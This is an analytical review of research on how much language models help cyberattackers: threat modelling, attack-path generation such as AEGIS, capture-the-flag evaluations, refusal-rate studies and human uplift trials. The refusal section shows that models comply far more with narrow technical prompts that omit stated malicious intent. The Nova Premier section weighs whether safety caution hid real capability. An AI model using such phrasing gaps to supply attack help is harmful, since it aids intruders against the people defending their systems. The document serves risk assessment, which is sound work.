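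Confirming a flaw means making the error happen, which can be hard even for someone who knows where the flaw is. In *Patch-to-PoC*, agents that could run code tried to reproduce publicly known Linux flaws. The two models tested succeeded on 55% and 65% of ordinary flaws, but on only 21% and 29% of those that depended on timing. Heelan's new flaw also depends on timing, and his post does not report a working exploit.

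An exploit must trigger the error, turn it into something useful to the attacker, do so reliably, and get past protections against it. In the case from *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, an agent worked out the cause of the Linux flaw and wrote a program that confirmed it. A protection in the kernel then stopped the program before it could do anything useful. A human expert had to find a way past that protection before the agent could complete the exploit.

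A text-only model that reports a vulnerability does more of the maintainer's work than of the attacker's. If the report identifies the right lines and explains the error, the maintainer can often write a fix without building an exploit or defeating any protection. Someone who knows the code well will also usually spot a false report faster than an outsider.

That advantage has limits. Maintainers also receive false reports from others who run models on their code, and Fort blames such reports for ending the program that paid people to report flaws in curl, a widely used download tool. A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic expects powerful language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warns that attackers could have the advantage at first.

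## Can a model turn a description of a system into a threat model or a workable attack plan?

Planning an attack or a defence takes more than finding a flaw in one program's code, because most systems consist of several programs, the people who use them and the outside companies they depend on. A threat model covers all of these. Language models can draft one from a written description of the system, and the draft may help an intruder as well as the owner.

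### Building a threat model by hand

Threat modelling means answering four questions: what the system is, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the work was good enough. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, starts from these questions.

For example, an analyst studying a small clinic whose patients book appointments on its website would first draw a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves around the system. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), these diagrams have four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. The clinic's diagram has three external entities (patients, receptionists and a company that sends reminders by text message), one process (the website) and one data store (the appointment database).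 Four data flows connect the website to the external entities and the database.

Next the analyst marks the trust boundaries, the places where information passes between parts of the system that deserve different amounts of trust. One boundary is between the internet and the website, because anyone can send the website anything. Another is between the clinic and the reminder company, whose security the clinic can't inspect.

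The analyst then lists what could go wrong at each element. A common scheme is STRIDE, short for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that you did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights you shouldn't have). All six apply to a process, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. Data flows and data stores are usually open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For the clinic this gives (3 × 2) + 6 + 3 + (4 × 3) = 27 entries, many of them as vague as "a patient can be spoofed". Most of the skill lies in turning such entries into concrete threats and discarding those that don't matter.

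An attack tree shows how someone could carry out a threat. The attacker's goal, such as reading another patient's appointments, is at the top, and the branches below it are ways to reach it. An attacker could log in as that patient, log in as a receptionist, or exploit a website that doesn't check whose appointment it is showing. These are "or" branches, so the clinic has to block every one. Logging in as a receptionist might require both a password and a code from the receptionist's phone. Those are "and" branches, so blocking either one prevents the login.

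Finally, the analyst ranks the threats. A simple way is to score each threat's likelihood and harm from 1 to 3 and multiply the two scores. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a receptionist's stolen password | 3 | 3 | 9 | Require a second login check for staff |
| A patient opens another patient's appointment | 2 | 3 | 6 | Check who owns the appointment on every request |
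| Fake bookings fill the calendar | 2 | 2 | 4 | Limit open bookings per patient |
| The reminder company leaks its messages | 1 | 2 | 2 | Leave the reason for the visit out of reminders |

Older software uses rules to automate the STRIDE step and produces entries like the 27 above. A language model is attractive because it might directly produce the concrete threats in the table.

### Comparisons with experts

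How much a language model leaves out depends on how much detail the examiner asks for. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the designs of 100 systems on Amazon's cloud and compared their answers with threat models by security engineers. With the most helpful instructions, GPT-4.1 covered 98.7% of the STRIDE categories in the experts' versions. That figure is not very informative, because STRIDE has six categories and a model that always listed all six would miss none. GPT-4.1 named only 50% of the MITRE ATT&CK techniques, 39% of the standard codes for types of weakness and 56% of the cloud services involved.

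*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two practice applications with known, deliberate flaws as its benchmark instead of experts' threat models, since experts disagree and miss things too. The researchers gave their own tool, built on GPT-5, diagrams and descriptions but no list of flaws. It covered all 7 flaws in one application. In the other it covered 46 of 63 from the diagram alone, and 58 when the researchers added documentation and merged the results of two setups. A conventional Microsoft tool covered 4 of the 7 and 35 of the 63. However, a flaw counted as covered if any listed threat described it or the condition behind it, and irrelevant threats were not penalized, so a tool can score well by producing a very long list.

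Models do worse at finding threats that experts notice and novices miss. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall and were particularly weak at finding the expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference lists, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of the experts'. Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had eight models sort threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories,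 and found that the gains from size were inconsistent and too small to make the results dependable.

Invented threats are harder to count than missing ones, because a threat that the expert didn't list may still be real. On one sample application, *threat modeling with llms* reports that a popular tool, StrideGPT, found 43% of the threats on the reference list, and that 14% of the threats it produced matched the list. A more elaborate system, in which a person checked the intermediate steps, found 86% of the listed threats, and 46% of the threats it produced matched. Somebody would still have to go through the other 54% one by one.

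Some scoring rules are so lenient that they hide the problem. In *AegisShield*, Grofsky (2025) compared over 8,000 generated threats with 243 expert ones from 15 published cases. A case counted as a success if, in more than half of 30 runs, at least one generated threat closely resembled an expert one. Each run produced 18 threats on average, so a typical run could meet this standard even if the other 17 were useless. Grofsky also reports that the tool linked 85% of its threats to an ATT&CK technique, but this figure doesn't measure whether the links were correct.

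In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) did check whether the links were right. Their system produced about 240 attack steps for each of seven applications and matched nearly every step to a technique, but only 29% of the matches were defensible. The weak part was a separate program that matched steps to techniques by similarity of wording. When one request to the same language model did the whole job, 63% of the matches were defensible. The threats, attack trees and fixes scored 0.63 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. The graders were language models, so these scores are weaker evidence than a comparison with experts.

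The most favourable comparison comes from the car industry. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to build attack trees from detailed descriptions of hardware, software versions and connections. On six systems, the trees scored 44% higher than the experts' for fitting the configuration and about twice as high for novelty. Penetration testers then confirmed 11 of the proposed attack paths on real cars, and the manufacturers fixed them. We can't tell from this count alone how many proposals failed. The system had learned from more than a thousand partial attack trees by experts, so it had much more information than a chatbot given a one-paragraph description.

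Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may leave out less, but the weaknesses in the scoring would remain.

### AEGIS and the value of trying things

AEGIS, which is unrelated to AegisShield, produces working attack paths rather than only a list of threats. Tung, Shi and colleagues (*AEGIS*, 2026) built it at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber testing centre for exercises in which defenders practise against a simulated intruder. Experts had previously needed up to 30 person-months to write two attack paths for one three-day exercise.

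The team first tried two existing agents on the 46-machine exercise network. Both found machines and possible vulnerabilities, but neither managed to move from one machine to another. One rejected an exploit because the version number looked wrong, though it might have worked and a skilled tester would have tried it. A text-only model can't try anything, so it has to guess at every step whether an action would work.

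AEGIS needs fewer guesses because it starts with far more information than an intruder would. It receives login details for every machine, and scripts use them to list the installed software and record which machines can reach which. A language model then looks for known vulnerabilities in that software, judges whether published exploits seem usable, and identifies possible configuration mistakes that might let someone in. An agent tries each exploit separately, from a machine in the same part of the network as the target. A search program then runs the successful exploits in sequence to build a chain, and tries another route when one fails. Each action takes 10 to 20 minutes.

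To prove that an exploit worked, the agent has to create a file in a particular place on the target. AEGIS then checks directly whether the file exists, because its designers didn't trust the language model to judge its own success.

If someone pasted in the software list and the search results, a text-only model could pick out the relevant vulnerabilities, compare published exploits and suggest an order of attack. But its output would be a list of candidates. Finding out which ones work on this network, and whether they still work one after another, requires running them.

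Six teams of defenders each faced two scenarios written by people and one by AEGIS, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 75 participants rated how much they had learned and how engaging, believable and challenging each scenario was. The average ratings for AEGIS's scenarios and the human-written ones differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations on all four questions, and the researchers treated differences within 0.5 standard deviations as equivalent. Another 54 participants gave no usable answers, and the researchers had chosen which of AEGIS's paths to include.

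The participants were judging the training, so their ratings don't show that the AEGIS attacks were as strong as the human ones. The AEGIS attacks were simpler, taking over three and four machines, compared with 11 and 28 in the human scenarios. AEGIS also had no way to keep its access to the network over time and needed some human guidance to avoid detection.

### Nova Premier's unfinished attacks

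An attack plan is useful only to an attacker who can carry it out. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., July 2025) reported that Amazon's most capable model answered cybersecurity questions better than its predecessor but did not consistently do better on 40 capture-the-flag challenges.

Of the six attempts described in detail, Nova Premier completed only the easiest. It recognised that a program was compressed, unpacked it, ran it and found the hidden string. In the other five, it chose a sensible approach but didn't finish. For example, one challenge supplied part of an encryption key, and the model explained how to rebuild the rest but didn't do the arithmetic or decrypt the message.

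Amazon says the model had the technical knowledge but was often cautious because of its safety training. Only one of the five unfinished attempts clearly supports this. In that attempt, a content filter stopped the model before it produced the exploit. The researchers report no filter or refusal in the other four, and where they mention caution, they call it a likely or possible cause.

Inability would produce much the same pattern, with success on the simplest challenge and unfinished work on those that need more steps. It would also explain why Nova Premier failed to finish a harmless task in a test of AI research skills. Asked to repair a damaged language model, it diagnosed the fault correctly but submitted a repair that crashed. The independent evaluator METR reviewed that part of the testing and saw no sign that refusals were hiding greater ability, though it recommended repeating some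 tests with the safeguards off. METR did not review the cybersecurity tests, so its findings are only indirect evidence about them.

Nova Premier wasn't especially cautious in biology either. It directly answered 78 of 120 sensitive questions, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model can be stricter about exploits than about biology, but I would want more than one blocked attempt before accepting caution as the main cause.

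Experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. Amazon could turn the filters off, rerun the five challenges on a version of the model without safety training, and see whether that model finishes them. It could also give the ordinary model harmless tasks that need the same arithmetic.

The scoring is also unclear. Krishna and colleagues state that they counted the challenges solved "in a single response", but the six accounts describe the model running commands and reading the results. A single response may mean one attempt with any number of commands. If it means one written answer without tools, the accounts must come from a different setup, and the solve rate is weak evidence of what an agent could do. The results therefore do not cleanly measure text-only advice.

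The unfinished attempts scored zero, but they may still help someone who only wants advice. In the key challenge, the model supplied the approach, and a competent programmer could do the missing arithmetic, but a novice would get stuck where the model did.

### Why plans are hard to judge on paper

A plan that is sound in general can still fail against a particular target. Suppose a model advises an intruder to log in to a clinic's website with a receptionist's stolen password. If staff can log in only from computers inside the clinic, an outsider fails at the first step. An expert marking the plan on paper would probably still accept it, because nothing in the plan shows that the restriction exists. A score based on how closely the plan's wording matches a reference answer wouldn't reveal the problem either.

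Yang and colleagues found that two real cars had the same route from the entertainment system to the door controls but needed different attacks, because their software and connections differed. Someone who knew only the route could not have told which attack would work on which car.

Fluent writing makes such errors easier to miss. In Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack criticises a published answer from Claude that mixed up targets, methods of attack and consequences. He calls it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Shostack sells training in threat modelling, but a small pilot study, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), gives his worry some support. All 21 participants who received a model's advice accepted its first answer, and most of them had little security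 training. The advice may have helped them overlook fewer threats, but people with access to a model also reported more false ones.

Verreydt and colleagues suggest that a useful threat description identifies the design flaw and a fix, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. One tool they looked at failed even the first criterion when it listed a defence, "log all successful and failed authentication attempts", as a threat.

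An attack plan needs more detail before anyone can rely on it. For each exploit, AEGIS records what access the attacker must already have, which machines must be able to connect, and what access the exploit should provide. A written plan with these details would let a reader rule out some steps without trying them. It would also help the reader notice when a step had failed and ask for a correction.

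Most of these details have to come from the target. The clinic can give a model its diagram, software versions and login rules, while an outsider has to discover or guess them. This favours the owner, but less so when the attacker is an employee, has already got in, or faces a standard setup that the manufacturer documents publicly. Tung and colleagues found that inside information helped AEGIS substantially, but they expect better models to depend on it less.

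## How is the help that text alone gives measured?

Examiners can rarely test a model's advice on a real target, so they use substitutes. Multiple-choice tests cost little, but answering questions is very different from carrying out an attack. Trials with people come closer to measuring real harm but cost far more. Estimates of real-world losses come closest, but they depend heavily on expert guesses.

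### Knowledge questions

In a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the examiner compares the model's score with the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores 70% probably answered about 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and got a quarter of the rest right by chance.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, note that these multiple-choice tests are easy to score and to produce in quantity. Writing questions that reflect real attacks and that a model can't have memorised is harder. The format also inflates the model's score, because every question includes the right answer among its options, which someone asking a chatbot for help can't provide. A good score also doesn't show that a reader could act on the answer, or even that the model could, as Nova Premier's unfinished challenges suggest.

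### Refusal rates

A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests or complies with them. It doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a model that answered every request wrongly would have a compliance rate of 100%. The result also depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses.

For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco gave three leading models 40 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, 100 requests from Meta's CyberSecEval 2, and 100 items of their own. Most of the 40 HarmBench requests were openly criminal. Each of the researchers' own items had an "intent" version, which stated the malicious purpose, and a "prompt" version, which asked a narrow technical question without mentioning that purpose.

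| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: CyberSecEval 2 | Complied: own intents | Complied: own prompts | Correct: own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Claude would have seemed very cautious if tested only on HarmBench, but it answered 93% of the technical questions. Lukošiūtė and Swanda don't think stricter refusals would solve this. Wiping a disk beyond recovery can protect an owner's privacy or destroy a victim's data, and the question doesn't show who is asking.

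A refusal rate also doesn't measure what happens after the refusal. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

### Graded answers to realistic requests

The last column of the table is harder to fill in, because somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote their 100 prompts by hand, starting from common techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. Each prompt is a request for help with one small job, such as finding the bug in a script, because AI companies' reports suggest that attackers use chatbots this way. A program marked some answers by looking for particular words. Other answers were scripts, which the researchers ran in an isolated environment to see whether they worked. They repeated everything five times.

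The models answered between a third and just over half of the prompts correctly. Refusals explain little of the shortfall. Gemini declined one prompt in ten, so its accuracy would have been at most 43% even if it had answered all of those correctly.

The researchers rightly call their results preliminary. No prompt covered initial access (getting into a system) or lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next), although many attacks depend on both. Advice on initial access depends on the exact target, so it is hard to test with a standard question. Word matching can also reject a correct answer that uses unexpected terms, but a manual check of some answers suggested this was not a serious problem.

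The margins of error are also misleading. The paper reports errors of 1 to 4 percentage points for accuracy, but these measure only how much the score varied across repeated runs of the same prompts. A different set of 100 prompts would shift the score further. For a score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of prompts alone is about 5 points, so Claude's lead over GPT-4 may be due to chance.

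The most important omission from Lukošiūtė and Swanda's study is a baseline for how well an attacker would do with just a search engine. An accuracy of 55% would be alarming if that attacker answered 10% of the questions correctly, but trivial if the attacker answered 60%. They recommend that future studies include this baseline.

### Why they judged the risk moderate

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, although the models complied with 90% of requests and got about half of them right. They counted accuracy as only one part of risk, which also depends on how often attackers would use the model and how much damage they would then do. They considered four outside influences on frequency and three on impact.

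| | Factor | Judgement of chat assistants in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Cost reduction | No significant saving |
| Frequency | Scaling | Somewhat faster work, but no dramatic increase in the number of targets |
| Frequency | Accessibility | Faster learning, but not enough for a complete novice to carry out a whole attack |
| Frequency | Evading defences | No change expected |
| Impact | Who would use it | A broad range of attackers, including state-backed groups |
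| Impact | Novelty | Existing techniques become quicker, but no new kinds of attack |
| Impact | More attackers | Little change, because users still need technical knowledge |

Their main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. Another count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. The researchers infer that writing the email was probably not what limited phishing, but they acknowledge that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the new tools.

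The premises about cost, speed and novices no longer hold for agents attacking undefended practice systems. In January 2025 an agent usually needed custom scaffolding and a very skilled person to build it. By April 2026 Sperisen and colleagues could solve every challenge from the earlier RAND trial with Claude Code, a ready-made agent, for under $20 in total and with no real security knowledge in their instructions. These premises have held up better for chatbots, since nearly everyone in the RAND trial failed the harder attack chains even with 2025 models.

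The accuracy figures are also dated. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected them to rise, and said they might become concerned about novices if a freely downloadable model without safety training scored much higher. Models have improved quickly, at least when they work alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the length of security task a model can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert.

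Critics of this kind of risk assessment argue that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so examiners should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities. Both points are reasonable, but later events have supported the critics. In January 2025, the difficulty of building an agent was a good reason not to be alarmed, but that difficulty had largely disappeared fifteen months later.

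### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Trials with people provide the missing baseline, because one group works without the model. If *p₀* is the success rate without the model and *p₁* the rate with it, uplift can mean the difference, *p₁* − *p₀*, or the ratio, *p₁* / *p₀*.

The ratio and the difference between two success rates can give very different impressions. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the rate, while a rise from 40% to 42% multiplies it by only 1.05, but both are gains of two percentage points. If 10,000 attackers each try once, either rise means 200 more successful attacks. Defenders would see twice as many successful attacks as before in the first case, but would hardly notice the increase in the second.

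Researchers measure uplift both as a difference and as a ratio. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines it as the difference between the risk with an AI assistant and the risk without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists earlier studies that report ratios of 1.70, 2.53 and 4.16, and others that report only how many people passed. Nobody can rank these results without knowing how often people succeed unaided. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 4.16 is possible only if fewer than about one in four people succeed unaided. An expert who already succeeds 80% of the time can't show a ratio above 1.25.

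Ratios are also unstable when success is rare. Suppose each group has 50 people, and one person succeeds without the model and two succeed with it. The ratio is 2. One more success in the group without the model would reduce it to 1, and one fewer would leave it undefined.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial needs enough people to distinguish the model's effect from chance. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. They usually plan for 80% power, which means a real effect of the expected size would produce a significant result in four trials out of five.

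Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two success rates. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the natural variation in each group, which is greatest when success is a coin toss. Suppose 30% of novices complete a task unaided and the researchers want to detect a rise to 48%:

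*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2496) / 0.18² = 7.84 × 0.4596 / 0.0324 ≈ 111

The trial needs about 111 people per group, or 222 altogether. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

| Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2.0 | 1,137 |
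| 40% | 42% | 2 points | 1.05 | 9,479 |
| 30% | 48% | 18 points | 1.6 | 111 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2.0 | 20 |

Naqvi and colleagues warn against planning a trial around a relative difference. The table shows why, since detecting a doubling takes twenty people per group in one case and more than a thousand in another. Trials must be largest where success is rarest, as it is for most serious attacks.

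A study needs even more participants if its groups are poorly controlled. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests in chemistry and biology, notes that people in the group without AI can use commercial chatbots after hours or hear the answers from other participants. If a fifth of that group secretly used a model and benefited as much as the people given one, the group's success rate would rise from 30% to 33.6%. The measured uplift would shrink from 18 percentage points to 14.4, and detecting it would take about 179 people per group.

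The order of the conditions also matters. In the 62-person study by Wan and colleagues, everyone used a search engine first and the model afterwards, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose the researchers can recruit only 39 people per group. If the model really raises success from 30% to 48%, their trial has about a 38% chance of producing a significant result. They will more likely report "no significant uplift", even though the model helps substantially.

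*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the trial missed it, and the test alone doesn't show which. A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Of those with a language model, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. A rough 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 better. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but the model could still have nearly doubled the completion rate.

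Small trials can also exaggerate uplift. With 39 people per group and the same success rates, a difference has to reach about 21 percentage points to count as significant. If the true uplift is 18 points, only trials that overestimate it will produce a significant result. If journals and companies publish mainly significant results, readers will mostly see overestimates.

Counting the steps each participant completes gives more information than recording only success or failure. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, uses this method to study script kiddies, unskilled attackers who rely on other people's programs. Its benchmark has eight tasks covering five ATT&CK tactics, and experts checked that each step was feasible. The researchers first tested ten models on the tasks and found that most wrote complete, working code. They then gave the tasks to 38 novices, who made 101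 attempts, some with code from a model and some with only the internet.

Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), though getting further does not necessarily mean completing an attack. They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, found no significant difference. It estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would outdo a random one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% means no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks to combine, which is plausible, since participants with the code did better in both analyses.

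### What each stage costs an attacker

A trial measures success on the tasks that its designers picked. Judging whether those tasks matter requires knowing which parts of a real attack are difficult. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind approached this by tracking the cost of typical attacks, which they compare to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a typical basket of goods.

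To choose which attacks to include, the researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past break-ins. They settled on seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that overload a service. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. Their evidence included detailed timelines of past attacks and experts' estimates of how demanding each stage was compared with the others.

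Bottlenecks matter because speeding up other steps does little to shorten an attack. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 60 to develop an exploit and 10 to write messages. A model that halves the writing time saves 5 hours, while one that halves the exploit development time saves 30.

The researchers then evaluated an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that test the bottleneck skills. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40%) and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that time mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

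Using these scores to estimate how much an attacker would save still takes judgement. An attacker also spends time on failed attempts, so a 40% success rate doesn't mean a 40% saving. And Gemini could run up to 30 commands per challenge itself, so the scores leave out the time and effort a person would need to run the same commands by hand.

### From scores to expected losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, estimates the harm in dollars. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, the expected annual loss is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from each success. The chance of success is the product of one probability for each ATT&CK tactic that the attack requires.

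Multiplication makes small changes add up quickly. In this invented example, AI raises every factor by a fifth.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $20.7 million |

The study expresses uplift as ratios. Here the "efficacy uplift", the ratio of the two success rates, is 1.2, and the "volume uplift", the ratio of the total numbers of attempts, is 1.44. The expected loss more than doubles, although a trial that measured only the success rate would have found a gain of one percentage point. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who overestimated each factor by a fifth would report double the true loss.

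The figures without AI come from past incidents, police and industry data, and an expert's review. These sources are incomplete because attackers don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. The figures with AI are based on two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty. They ask experts to assume that a model can solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking, and to estimate what each factor would be if attackers had that model.

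No data connect a benchmark task to factors such as the number of ransomware gangs, so this step relies on careful guesswork. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, discussed the results with the others and revised their estimates. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

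The nine experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and one real expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the real experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the real experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

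With the AI of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine models. They fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder the attackers. Part of the fall is probably due to the method. When most losses are modest but a few are enormous, those few raise the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left out these extremes, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

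In their models, the researchers also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do nothing new in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree, which is not possible with a verdict such as "moderate".

Both benchmarks test agents, so the dollar figures are weak evidence about text-only use. An analyst could replace the benchmark scores with results from trials in which people followed written advice. The researchers agree that such trials would measure the effect more directly, but point out that they are expensive, can't include state spies and cover only models that already exist. A trial would also mainly help estimate the chance of success. The analyst would still need other sources to estimate the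 number of attackers, the number of attempts and the loss from each success.

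## What have controlled trials with people found?

Few researchers have tested whether a chatbot helps people carry out an attack rather than describe one. Meta did so in 2024 and RAND in 2025, both using practice systems. Neither found good evidence that more people finished an attack with a chatbot's help, although novices seemed to get further. Biology is a useful comparison because a chatbot can't do physical experiments itself and can only help a person do them. Trials in biology have found large gains on some written tasks and much smaller gains in laboratory work.

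### Meta's study of Llama 3

Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees to test whether the company's Llama 3 405B model would help attackers. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half, called novices in the study, had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking a practice system with only a search engine for help, then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with Llama in a chat window. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, such as surveying the network or exploiting a vulnerability.

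Novices completed 22% more phases with Llama and spent about nine minutes less on each, though no novice finished either challenge. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with Llama and saved less than two minutes on each. Results varied so much from person to person that neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant.

The fixed order makes the novices' gain hard to interpret. Suppose a novice completes 2 phases in the first hour, and that an hour of practice adds 0.3 of a phase and Llama adds 0.1. The novice completes 2.4 phases in the second hour, a gain of 20%, but three-quarters of that gain comes from practice. An identical novice who uses Llama first completes 2.1 phases with it and then 2.3 without it, so the model seems to do harm. Averaging the two differences (+0.4 and −0.2) gives 0.1, Llama's actual contribution. The researchers could have made this correction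 if half the participants had started with the model.

Other problems could have hidden a benefit, so the bias could go either way. Wan and colleagues mention that the second hour may have overlapped with participants' scheduled meetings, and that some were reluctant to interrupt Llama's long answers because they wanted observers to have the complete output. Practice probably mattered less to the experts, who had less to learn from an hour on a training site.

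The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. One found Llama good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. Another complained that it "often decreased efficiency by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be". Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent, and acknowledged that a study like theirs could detect only large effects. The study is reasonable evidence that a 2024 chatbot did not transform anyone's abilities within an hour, but it supports few conclusions beyond that.

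### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

Aguirre and colleagues avoided practice effects by assigning each person to only one condition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out which kinds of attacker gain most from AI, particularly among people below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants could use leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

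Sperisen and colleagues, who later gave the same challenges to agents, add that participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges. Some of the "technical" participants had a background in cybersecurity.

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points | Generally not |
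| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Generally not |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI | No |

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but the estimate is imprecise. If novices made up half of the participants and 30% of them could finish the easiest chain unaided, a rough 95% confidence interval would run from 3 points worse with AI to 39 points better. The evidence that novices benefited more than technical participants is even weaker. The two gains differ by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way on the same assumptions. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence as limited, though they note that it fits other studies in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers.

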